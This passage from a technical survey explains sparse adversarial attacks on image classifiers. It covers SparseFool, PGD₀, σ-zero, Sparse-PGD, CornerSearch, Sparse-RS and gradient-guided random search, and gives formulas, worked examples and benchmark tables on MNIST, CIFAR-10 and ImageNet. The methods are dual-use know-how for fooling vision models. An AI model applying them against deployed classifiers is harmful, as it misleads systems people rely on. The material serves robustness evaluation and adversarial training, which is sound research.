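*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) shows that this idea fails if one ignores the range of valid pixel values. An ℓ1 version of an older attack, DeepFool, fooled an ImageNet classifier on almost every image by changing 0.037 per cent of the pixels, but many of the new values lay outside the valid range. Clipping them to that range reduced the success rate to 13 per cent.

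SparseFool respects the range from the start. It runs the ordinary ℓ2 version of DeepFool to find a nearby point x_B just across the boundary. The normal w at that point is the gradient of the new class's logit minus the gradient of the original class's logit. SparseFool then solves

minimise ‖δ‖₁ subject to w·(x + δ − x_B) = 0 and every pixel in its valid range

by changing one input at a time, in order of |wᵢ|. It moves the input by

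|w·(x − x_B)| / |wᵢ|

in the direction of the sign of wᵢ, and clips the result. If the image still has not reached the plane, that input has hit its limit, so SparseFool leaves it there and moves on to the next.

Suppose an image has three inputs with values 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, the plane has normal w = (0.5, −0.4, 0.2), and the remaining distance w·(x_B − x) is 0.5. Input 1 would have to rise by 0.5/0.5 = 1 to cover this distance alone, but it can rise by only 0.6 before reaching its maximum of 1. That rise covers 0.3 and leaves 0.2, so input 2 has to fall by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, from 0.7 to 0.2. The image then reaches the plane with only inputs 1 and 2 changed.

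This assumes that the gradient hardly changes direction over the distance the attack travels. Modas and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which decision boundaries had low average curvature near natural images. However, a sparse perturbation can move the image so far that the plane no longer matches the boundary. SparseFool therefore checks the label after each round and, if it has not changed, estimates a new plane from the current image. It can also aim at a plane beyond the boundary, at x + λ(x_B − x) with λ above 1. With a higher λ, the attack succeeds in fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

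| Network | SparseFool success | JSMA success | SparseFool, median pixels changed | JSMA, median pixels changed | SparseFool time | JSMA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.9% | 95.7% | 1.66% | 4.85% | 0.14 s | 0.66 s |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 98.1% | 1.07% | 2.25% | 0.34 s | 6.28 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 1.27% | 3.91% | 0.69 s | 8.73 s |

JSMA was at a disadvantage in this test because Modas and colleagues gave it a random target class, although they counted any wrong answer as a success, while SparseFool moved towards the nearest wrong class. This disadvantage is less likely to explain why SparseFool was faster. Its speed allowed them to run it on ImageNet, where it fooled four networks on every image, changing between 0.14 and 0.29 per cent of the pixels in 5 to 10 seconds. Changing a similar number of randomly chosen elements to black or white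 values succeeded on at most 18.2 per cent of the images.

The ±255 range was also wider than necessary. When Modas and colleagues limited the change to each element, the number of changed pixels stayed almost constant until the limit dropped below about 25. Under tighter limits, the attack still succeeded on every image, but it changed more pixels.

SparseFool still changes noticeably more pixels than necessary. On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack, a slow evolutionary search, changed only 0.15 to 0.2 per cent of the pixels. Croce and Hein later compared JSMA, the Carlini-Wagner attack and SparseFool on their own networks.

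| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST median pixels | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |

On CIFAR-10, SparseFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack were about equally sparse, but SparseFool took 1 second per image and the Carlini-Wagner attack took 283. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack was hardly sparser than JSMA and failed on one image in eight, although the paper that introduced it had reported complete success on a different network. CornerSearch, a black-box search over pixels, needed a median of only 2 pixels on CIFAR-10, so SparseFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack could have been much sparser there.

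### PGD₀: keep only k pixels after each step

Croce and Hein's own white-box attack, PGD₀, has a fixed budget. It adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a step that increases the classifier's loss and then moves to the nearest allowed image. The set of images with at most k changed pixels is not convex, but finding the nearest one turns out to be easy. With x for the original image and x′ for the current one, an iteration is

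z = x′ + η·∇L(x′)/‖∇L(x′)‖₁

x′ ← P_k(z)

where L is the loss on the correct class, η is the step size and P_k is the projection. P_k clips every value of z to the valid range, which gives z*, and computes a gain for each pixel:

gainᵢ = ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖² − ‖zᵢ − z*ᵢ‖²

This is the extra squared distance from z if pixel i returns to its original value instead of taking its clipped value. PGD₀ keeps the clipped values of the k pixels for which this extra distance is largest and restores the rest.

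A version with a limit ε on magnitude uses the same rule. It clips each channel to the range from x − ε to x + ε, as well as to the valid range, before computing the gains. The limit can change which pixels PGD₀ chooses, as in this example with three greyscale pixels and ε = 0.1:

| Pixel | Original | After the step | Clipped, no limit | Gain | Clipped, with limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
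| A | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

With a budget of one pixel, PGD₀ changes pixel B if there is no limit and pixel A if there is one. Pixel A moved furthest in the step, but most of that movement took it out of range.

The gain measures distance rather than damage to the classifier, so PGD₀ uses the size of a pixel's gradient to estimate how useful the pixel is to the attack, without checking what a full change to it would do. The projection also resets every unselected pixel to its original value at each step. An unselected pixel must therefore overtake a selected one in a single step, which makes the selection hard to revise. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) describes PGD₀ as very likely to get stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

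PGD₀'s strength is its speed. A run for one value of k took 0.06 seconds on MNIST and 0.19 seconds on CIFAR-10, though a full curve of robust accuracy needs a separate run for every k. With 10 pixels, PGD₀ reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from about 88 to 7 per cent. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, also with 10 pixels, PGD₀ succeeded almost twice as often as JSMA.

The speed made it practical to train networks against sparse attacks. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD₀ examples with up to 20 changed pixels, and its robust accuracy against 10-pixel PGD₀ attacks was 54.8 per cent. Networks trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks reached only 22.6 and 25.4 per cent. These figures overstate robustness if PGD₀ is a weak attack, and Zhong and Liu report that networks trained on PGD₀ examples perform poorly against stronger sparse attacks.

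### σ-zero: a smooth substitute for the count

Cinà and colleagues replaced the count itself with a smooth function. In σ-zero, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, every element of the perturbation contributes

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where σ is a small positive constant. The contribution is 0 for an unchanged element, ½ when |δᵢ| equals √σ, and close to 1 for a much larger change. Adding up the contributions gives the surrogate for the ℓ0 count.

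| Change to one element | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The graph of a pixel's contribution against its change is a valley that touches zero where the change is zero and levels off towards 1 on both sides. The valley reaches half its height at changes of ±0.32 when σ = 0.1, ±0.03 when σ = 0.001 (the value Cinà and colleagues use), and ±0.003 when σ = 0.00001. As σ shrinks towards zero, the valley narrows and the graph approaches that of the true count. For the five-pixel perturbation (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0, 0.2), whose true count is 3, these three values of σ give 1.54, 2.96 and 3.00.

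A smaller σ brings the surrogate closer to the count but reduces its slope for changes much larger than √σ. The slope there is about 2σ/|δᵢ|³, so doubling the change divides the slope by eight. Minimising the surrogate therefore mainly shrinks the smallest changes, which are usually the easiest to remove.

With d for the number of elements, σ-zero minimises

L(x + δ) + (1/d)·Σᵢ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ)

where L is the margin plus 1 while the classifier is right, and 0 once it is wrong. The surrogate term is always below 1, so every successful perturbation has a lower objective than every unsuccessful one. Each iteration does the following:

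1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry, so that this entry becomes 1 or −1.
2. Move δ against the gradient by a step size η, which starts at 1, and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Set to zero every element of δ smaller than a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3.
4. Reduce η according to a fixed schedule. If the image now fools the classifier, raise τ by 0.01·η; otherwise lower it by the same amount.
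5. Save δ if it succeeds with fewer changed elements than any earlier perturbation.

The threshold is necessary because a smooth surrogate leaves many elements close to zero but not exactly there, and each would count as a change. It also makes the attack sparse from the first step. Suppose four elements have normalised gradients of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 and enough room to move. After the first step their changes have sizes 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold sets the last two to zero.

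The normalisation helps explain why σ-zero doesn't need a weight like Carlini and Wagner's c. While the classifier is right, the gradient comes mostly from the margin. Once the classifier is wrong, L has no gradient, and dividing by the largest entry scales up the surrogate's gradient however small the factor 1/d is. The attack therefore alternates between finding an adversarial image and making it sparser.

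With a step size of 1, the first step extrapolates from the derivative at the original image to a change across the entire pixel range. This is less risky in σ-zero than in a method that cannot undo its choices, because an element set to zero can return in any later iteration, especially after failures have lowered the threshold. One weakness is that the threshold removes changes based only on their size. When Carlini and Wagner used that criterion, they changed 1.5 times as many pixels as with their gradient-based score.

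Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero with the same settings on 18 models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for 1,000 iterations each. They report that it always reached 100 per cent success with a large enough budget, and that it outperformed 11 competing attacks in success rate, perturbation size and efficiency. The minimum-norm attacks in the comparison include SparseFool but not JSMA, so the gain over JSMA was not measured directly. The algorithm does show that σ-zero takes less computation than JSMA, because it needs only one gradient per iteration and no search over pairs of pixels.

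### Sparse-PGD: separating position from magnitude

A sparse attack has to choose which pixels to change and how much to change them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoAdversary*, object that JSMA, the Carlini-Wagner attack, SparseFool and PGD₀ all pick pixels by a hand-made rule and attack them in a separate step. Their method multiplies the perturbation by a mask that a small neural network produces during the attack. To get each mask value, it multiplies the network's output by a factor α and applies a sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. As α grows (from 0.1 to 100 on CIFAR-10), the mask values move towards 0 or 1. If α is too large at the start, the mask is fixed before the network has learned anything, and the choice of pixels is effectively random.

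Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD also uses a mask but has no network to train, and it keeps to an exact pixel budget. It writes the perturbation as

δ = p ⊙ m

where p holds a magnitude for every channel of every pixel, m holds a 0 or 1 for every pixel, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Since m can only jump between 0 and 1, Sparse-PGD keeps a continuous score sᵢ for each pixel. It puts a 1 in the mask for the k highest scores and a 0 everywhere else. The updates are

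p ← clip(p + α·sign(gₚ))

s ← s + β·gₛ/‖gₛ‖₂

with step sizes α and β. The clipping keeps x + p within the valid range. The gradient for the scores is

gₛ = ∇L ⊙ p ⊙ sigmoid′(s)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. Selecting the top k has no useful derivative, so Sparse-PGD pretends in this step that the mask is sigmoid(s). A pixel's score rises if its stored magnitude would increase the loss. This assumes that the gradient at the current sparse image also describes pixels that are not yet part of the perturbation.

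The gradient for p has two versions. The projected gradient, ∇L ⊙ m, is zero for every pixel outside the mask. The unprojected gradient, ∇L ⊙ sigmoid(s), is usually non-zero everywhere. As an example, three pixels have scores 2, 1 and −1, with a budget of one pixel and a loss gradient of (0.1, −0.4, 0.3).

| Pixel | Score | Mask | Projected gradient | Unprojected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
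| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

With the projected gradient, only pixel 1 gets a new magnitude. Pixels 2 and 3 keep their old magnitudes, which may still be the random initial ones, and the score update uses those values. With the unprojected gradient, all three magnitudes move by α, because the update uses only the gradient's signs. If pixel 2 later enters the mask, it already has a magnitude that suits the current loss.

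Zhong and Liu say that the projected gradient is better at improving the current set of pixels, while the unprojected gradient is better at finding a new one. They therefore run both versions and combine the results. To escape a poor selection, Sparse-PGD also draws new random scores whenever the attack has failed and the mask has stayed the same for three consecutive iterations.

Like σ-zero, Sparse-PGD computes only one gradient per iteration and then ranks one score per pixel. Ranking the 50,176 scores of a 224 × 224 image takes far less computation than JSMA's search over pairs. Zhong and Liu report that Sparse-PGD beats other white-box sparse attacks, especially with few iterations, and that networks trained on its examples are the most robust to sparse attacks. They point out that SparseFool and GreedyFool do not enforce a strict budget, and that their success rates drop sharply when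 their perturbations are cut to k pixels.

### Transfer to models the attacker has not seen

A black-box attacker can run these attacks on a different model and hope that the perturbation also works on the target, but sparse perturbations rarely do. Modas and colleagues made SparseFool perturbations on three ImageNet networks and tested each set on the other two. Success rates ranged from 8.2 per cent (VGG-16 to DenseNet-161) to 28.2 per cent (DenseNet-161 to VGG-16). On all three networks, the changed pixels lay around the same important parts of the picture, such as an animal's head, but their exact arrangement differed.

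*Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attributes poor transfer between models to overfitting, in which the attack fits the perturbation so closely to one model that it depends on features other models do not share. This is especially plausible for sparse attacks. They select pixels where one model's derivative is large, and if another model's derivative is small at one of those pixels, few other changed pixels can compensate.

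Their alternative, TSAA, trains a generator, a neural network that produces a perturbation for an image in one pass. The generator outputs positions and amplitudes separately, and a random quantisation step allows both to be trained together. Because the generator learns from many images, it should find weaknesses less specific to a single picture and a single set of derivatives. At similar sparsity, He and colleagues report much better transfer. Once trained, the generator was also 700 times faster than attacks that run an optimisation for every image.

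A generator has no pixel budget. Its training loss is an adversarial term plus λ times a sparsity term, and the attacker finds out how many pixels a given λ leads to only after training. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, adjust λ during training instead. After every pass through the training data, they measure the average share of changed pixels, ρ, and compare it with a target ρ*:

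e = (ρ − ρ*)/ρ*

v ← (1 − c)·v + κ·e

λ ← max(0, λ + v)

Here κ sets the size of the adjustment, and c determines how quickly earlier adjustments fade. If the target is 10 per cent and the generator changes 20 per cent of the pixels, e is 1 and λ goes up quickly. If it changes 5 per cent, e is −0.5, which pushes λ down.

Song and Jung made perturbations using ResNet-50 as the source model and tested them on ten other ImageNet classifiers, five of them convolutional networks and five Transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. No channel could change by more than 10/255. Besides TSAA, they trained GPG, which steers the generator towards perturbations made by PGD, and EGS-TSSA, which restricts TSAA to regions that matter to the source model. "DFC" marks the versions with density feedback control. The last column gives the average success rate over all ten targets, where an attack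 counts as successful only if it changed at most 10 per cent of the pixels in that image.

| Attack | Mean pixels changed | Success on ResNet-50 | Five convolutional networks | Five Transformers | All ten, at most 10% per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 10.0% | 100% | 18.8% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 10.0% | 99.95% | 14.5% | 5.7% | 10.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 10.0% | 99.95% | 20.3% | 6.9% | 13.6% |
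| SparseFool | 12.9% | 100% | 13.7% | 4.6% | – |
| GreedyFool | 12.7% | 100% | 15.6% | 5.9% | – |
| TSAA | 10.9% | 75.4% | 25.2% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| TSAA with DFC | 10.0% | 84.6% | 40.8% | 12.7% | 15.7% |
| GPG | 11.7% | 80.7% | 33.0% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| GPG with DFC | 10.8% | 83.1% | 42.1% | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.2% | 76.8% | 29.2% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| EGS-TSSA with DFC | 10.9% | 87.5% | 29.5% | 8.5% | 9.0% |

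These perturbations are far less sparse than those in the earlier tests. Ten per cent of a 224 × 224 image is about 5,000 pixels, yet the five gradient attacks fooled unseen convolutional networks on at most one in five images. Stopping just past the decision boundary can't fully explain the poor transfer, because PGD₀ is designed to raise the loss as far as its budget allows and transferred no better than Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient. The two versions of Sparse-PGD were equally successful on ResNet-50, but the version with the unprojected gradient transferred clearly better to the convolutional networks.

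The generators TSAA and GPG lead when the 10 per cent pixel limit applies on average, but more than 60 per cent of their perturbations exceed it. When the limit applies to every image, both fall behind PGD₀. Density feedback puts them ahead again, partly because more images stay within the limit. It raised TSAA's success rate by 9.3 percentage points, and Song and Jung attribute 5.5 of those points to more effective perturbations on the same images.

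They traced the improvement by following GPG through training. With a fixed λ, the generator dropped 31 to 44 per cent of its chosen pixels at every pass, including many that were more useful than randomly chosen ones. When they raised λ near the end to reach the target, the transfer rate fell from 24.6 to 19.9 per cent. With feedback, λ first rose too far and then fell, and the transfer rate recovered as the generator added pixels again. Feedback did not help EGS-TSSA, probably because that attack can add pixels only in regions that matter to the source model.

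The gains were also uneven across targets. TSAA's success rate rose from 32.3 to 75.3 per cent on Wide ResNet-50, which is closely related to the source network, and from 28.7 to 59.1 per cent on DenseNet-161. On Inception-v3 it fell from 13.5 to 11.9 per cent. Song and Jung used only one source model, so the average may be higher partly because some of the targets closely resemble ResNet-50.

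## Searching over sets of pixels, and comparing attacks at equal budgets

Gradient attacks use derivatives to estimate how a change to the image would affect the classifier's output. An attack can also make the change and run the classifier on the altered image. This measures the effect exactly, even where derivatives are misleading, and it requires only the classifier's scores, so it works for black-box attackers. However, testing each candidate takes one run of the classifier, known as a query. There are far too many sets of pixels to test them all, so the main design choice is which candidates to test.

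### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, examined how often a single pixel is enough. A candidate consists of five numbers, which are the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions and each pixel can take 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion candidates. Su and colleagues searched them with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidates by combining them:

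1. Draw 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. Create 400 children. Each child is one randomly chosen candidate plus half the difference between two others.
3. Query the classifier on each child, and let it replace its parent if it does better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 generations.

If the three candidates used to make a child lie in columns 10, 20 and 14, the child lies in column 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. Early on, the candidates are far apart, so the children are spread across the image. As the candidates gather around good solutions, the differences between them shrink and the search takes smaller steps. A child competes only with its own parent, so the search can keep candidates in several promising regions at once, which makes it less likely to settle on a poor solution.

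On CIFAR-10, the attack aimed to raise the probability of a chosen target class and stopped early once that probability passed 50 per cent. On ImageNet, it aimed to lower the probability of the correct class. A full run takes about 40,000 queries.

Su and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks, using 500 images for each. They aimed at all nine wrong classes and counted an image as fooled if at least one attempt succeeded. Changing one pixel fooled the networks on 63.5 to 72.9 per cent of the images. The images came from Kaggle's version of the test set, which includes rotated, clipped and blurred pictures and some with random bad pixels. On the original test set, with a more restricted version of the attack, the rates were 22.6 to 35.2 per cent. On ImageNet, changing one pixel fooled AlexNet, an older network, on 16 per cent of the images.

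*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) uses the same search settings but counts an attack as successful only if the network classified the original image correctly. Su and colleagues picked their Kaggle images at random from the test set, so their higher rates may include some images that the network misclassified before the attack.

### CornerSearch: test every pixel, then combine

In the one-pixel attack, each additional pixel adds five numbers to a candidate. CornerSearch, by Croce and Hein, keeps the search manageable by first testing every pixel alone. It tries eight extreme colours per pixel, the corners of the colour cube, which takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image.

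For every wrong class, CornerSearch ranks these one-pixel changes by the logit of that class minus the logit of the correct class. Another ranking uses whichever wrong class comes out highest. If one of the changes already fools the classifier, the attack stops. Otherwise it combines k changes from the top N of a ranking, and draws the change at rank i with probability

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1)/N²

With N = 100, as in the experiments on CIFAR-10, the top change has a 1.99 per cent chance of being drawn and the last one a 0.01 per cent chance. Half of all draws come from the top 29. CornerSearch tests 1,000 combinations per ranking with k = 2, then another 1,000 with k = 3, and so on up to k = 50.

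No combination depends on the result of an earlier one, so the classifier can process them in large batches, and a bad early choice cannot restrict later ones. But the attack ranks each pixel in isolation, so two pixels that work only as a pair may both rank too low for the attack to combine them.

On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch succeeded on 99.6 per cent of the images and changed 2.75 pixels on average. The Pointwise Attack, a black-box method that starts from a successful perturbation and removes changes, needed 4.63. Croce and Hein tested the attacks on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. With a budget of 100 pixels, CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0 per cent of the images, SparseFool on 49.4 per cent and PGD₀ on 39.3 per cent. But CornerSearch took about 55 times as long as SparseFool, because its first stage alone makes 401,408 queries for a 224 × 224 image.

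A second version of CornerSearch hides its changes in textured areas, using the local limit on each pixel described earlier. For every colour channel, it computes the standard deviation over the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, does the same vertically, and takes the square root of the smaller value:

σᵢⱼ = √min(σᵢⱼ horizontal, σᵢⱼ vertical)

Channel j of pixel i can then take the values (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ)·xᵢⱼ, with λᵢ between −κ and κ. If a channel has the value 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.04, then σ is 0.2. With κ = 0.4, the setting for CIFAR-10, the channel can fall to 0.46 or rise to 0.54. A pixel's three channels share λᵢ, so CornerSearch needs to test only two extremes per pixel, one darker and one brighter.

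With up to 100 such changes, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept a robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent. A version of PGD₀ with the same limits reduced it to 27.6 per cent, but that attack always uses its whole budget, whereas CornerSearch usually changes only a few pixels.

### Sparse-RS: swap pixels and keep what works

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, replaced the expensive first stage with a random search that builds on its own successes. It starts with k random pixels, each set to a random corner of the colour cube, and repeats three steps:

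1. Restore some of the changed pixels, chosen at random.
2. Pick the same number of unchanged pixels at random and set each to a random corner.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new set if the loss has fallen, and go back to the old set if it has not.

In untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin. The number of swapped pixels shrinks on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient method reduces its step size. If k is 20 and the starting fraction is 0.8, the first steps swap 16 pixels and the last steps swap one. Every candidate has exactly k changed pixels, so the attack needs no projection or penalty to stay within its budget.

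On ImageNet, with 50 pixels (0.1 per cent of the image) and 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS reduced the robust accuracy of VGG-16 to 1.8 per cent and that of ResNet-50 to 4.2 per cent. PGD₀ had full access to the models but left their robust accuracy at 13.0 and 18.8 per cent. CornerSearch left it at 18 and 28 per cent on a smaller sample, even with 600,000 queries per image. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16 on every image, and half of the images took 25 queries or fewer.

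Surprisingly, an attack without gradients beats attacks that use them. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the set of allowed perturbations, which consists of separate pieces that continuous steps explore badly.

All these searches use the classifier's scores. Some sparse attacks need only its final labels, and *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) extends these to segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel of an image.

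### Sparse-AutoAttack: three attacks as a yardstick

Gradient attacks and random search fail on different models. On one ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network, Zhong and Liu measured a robust accuracy of 5.8 per cent under Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient and 10.5 per cent under Sparse-RS, each with 20 pixels. On a network trained on Sparse-PGD examples, Sparse-RS was the stronger attack, and robust accuracy was 61.8 per cent under it and 81.7 per cent under Sparse-PGD. An evaluation that uses only one of these attacks can badly overstate a model's robustness.

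Zhong and Liu combined them into an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, then Sparse-PGD with the projected gradient, then Sparse-RS, for 10,000 iterations each. Once an attack succeeds on an image, the image counts as broken and the later attacks skip it. A forward pass runs the classifier once, while a backward pass computes the gradient and takes about as much computation as two forward passes. If all three attacks fail on an image, the ensemble has therefore used the equivalent of 70,000 forward passes on it.

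### GRS: the gradient proposes and the loss decides

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces gradient-guided random search (GRS), a single attack meant to replace this ensemble. The paper treats every attack with a pixel budget as a proposal followed by an acceptance rule. The proposal is a new set of pixels and colours, and the rule determines whether the search moves there. Sparse-PGD takes its proposals from the gradient and accepts all of them, while Sparse-RS makes random proposals and accepts only those that lower the loss. GRS combines gradient-based proposals with Sparse-RS's acceptance rule.

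A bound shows why accepting every gradient step is risky. Suppose an attack changes one more pixel by v, which has one entry per colour channel, and g is the gradient of the margin for that pixel. The gradient predicts a change in the margin of g·v. The true change, Δm, depends on the gradient along the whole path from the old colour to the new one. If the gradient shifts by at most λ per unit of distance, then after a fraction t of the path it is off by at most λt‖v‖. Adding up the errors along the path gives

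|Δm − g·v| ≤ λ‖v‖²/2 ≤ 3λ/2

The last step holds because each of the three channels can move by at most 1. The constant λ measures the model's local curvature. If λ is 0.4 and the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.5, the error can be as large as 0.6, so the margin may fall by 1.1 or rise by 0.1. An attack that moves each channel by at most 8/255 has an error bound about a thousand times smaller, which helps explain why gradients work much better for attacks that change the whole image slightly.

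The curvature λ is hard to estimate, so the study measures how well the gradient predicts the effect of adding or removing a pixel. It pauses a search before step 100 and again before step 1,000, and computes the true effect for each pixel individually. The measurements, which led to five design rules, cover 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet models, most from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained classifiers. The correlations below are from just before step 1,000. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative one means that the predicted and true effects tend to move in opposite directions.

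Rule 1 is to accept a candidate only if the true loss improves. The correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was 0.10 to 0.28 on the nine RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet. It was −0.29 and −0.13 on two networks trained on Sparse-PGD examples.

This rule can greatly speed up the search even when the gradient is useless. In a toy model, 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attack that may change 20 pixels needs 10 helpful ones to succeed. Swapping one pixel at a time and keeping only the improvements takes about 300 steps, whereas accepting every random set succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps.

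Rule 2 is to follow the gradient's ranking only loosely when adding pixels. GRS scores a pixel by how much the margin is predicted to fall if each of the pixel's channels moves to 0 or 1, whichever lowers the margin more. For example, a pixel with the colour (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the gradient (−0.3, 0.1, −0.2) would move to (1, 0, 1), for a score of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.31. GRS then picks pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's score exceeds the average.

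The temperature T controls how strongly GRS favours high scores. A pixel scoring two standard deviations above the average is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as an average one if T = 1, but only 1.6 times as likely if T = 4. GRS uses T = 4 because the top of the ranking is unreliable. On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the predicted effect of adding a pixel from the top 0.1 per cent, based on the gradient, was to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but the margin rose by 0.02 to 0.05. With T = 1, robust accuracy on two ImageNet models was 13.0 and 11.0 per cent, compared with 7.4 and 7.8 per cent with T = 4.

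Rule 3 is to follow the ranking more closely when removing pixels than when adding them, because the gradient predicts the effect of removing a changed pixel much better than the effect of adding a new one. On the four adversarially trained ImageNet models, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing pixels, but only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding them. GRS therefore uses T = 1 for removals.

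Rule 4 gives each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the signs of its gradient and keeps it. The signs gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 26 to 36 per cent of cases on the RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 and in 15 to 23 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random guess. Using a quarter of the steps to adjust colours afterwards did not make the attack stronger.

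Rule 5 is not to propose a pixel again until GRS accepts a candidate. The gradient stays the same until then, so without this rule GRS would keep proposing the same few high-scoring pixels.

The number of pixels GRS swaps in each step decreases on the same kind of schedule as in Sparse-RS. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, as in Sparse-PGD.

### Results with equal budgets

The comparison gives every attack the same pixel budget and 10,000 iterations or queries. It covers 5 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 configurations (12 models, one tested at two budgets). The table shows robust accuracy for three of the CIFAR-10 networks. The sparse-trained network is the stronger of two that Zhong and Liu trained on Sparse-PGD examples.

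| Attack | Standard network, 5 pixels | ℓ∞-trained, 20 pixels | Sparse-trained, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 61.1% | 49.3% | 83.3% |
| σ-zero | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.8% |
| PGD₀ | 23.5% | 23.7% | 85.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 18.6% | 15.7% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 8.7% | 9.4% | 84.0% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8% | 7.2% | 61.4% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 5.7% | 6.3% | 61.3% |
| GRS | 6.0% | 4.6% | 58.0% |

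The columns are not comparable with one another because the attacks on the standard network had a smaller budget. With 10 pixels, both GRS and sparse-AutoAttack reduced that network's robust accuracy to 0.1 per cent.

Attacks that run for the same number of iterations can also use different amounts of computation. GRS uses three times as much computation per step as Sparse-RS, but less than half as much as the full ensemble. GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while running all three members of the ensemble on every image took 527 to 699 seconds.

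The test is somewhat unfair to σ-zero because it is a minimum-norm attack that counts elements instead of pixels. σ-zero did much better on ImageNet with a budget of 50 pixels, where it matched GRS on two of the five models. GreedyPixel and PGD₀ stayed far behind on ImageNet too.

The 18 main settings are the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and the 5 ImageNet models attacked with 50 pixels. GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack on eight of them and level with it on nine. Its largest lead on ImageNet was on XCiT, a Transformer, whose robust accuracy was 26.4 per cent under GRS, 28.4 per cent under sparse-AutoAttack, 30.5 per cent under the better version of Sparse-PGD and 40.3 per cent under Sparse-RS.

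In the main settings, GRS clearly lost only on an ℓ2-trained ResNet-18, which kept 6.4 per cent accuracy under GRS and 4.7 per cent under the ensemble. An earlier version of GRS with 23,000 steps, which used about as much computation as the ensemble, left 5.6 per cent. Outside the main settings, GRS lost on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with 100 pixels, 0.9 per cent to 0.3 per cent. On the same model with 50 pixels, it was significantly weaker in one of three runs with different random seeds. GRS needs gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS for an attacker who sees only scores.

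Removing parts of GRS shows that Rule 1 matters most. When the attack accepted every candidate, robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points on five CIFAR-10 configurations and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet. Removing all use of the gradient from the earlier version raised it by only 1.3 to 5.9 points on the same CIFAR-10 configurations. Sparse-RS already had Rule 1, and the gradient adds a smaller but consistent gain.

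On the sparse-trained network in the table, the gradient's rankings are worse than random both for adding and for removing pixels. GRS still beat Sparse-RS there by 3.4 points. The ablation shows that GRS's gradient-based choices contributed, but there is no explanation yet for why they did.

### Training against sparse attacks

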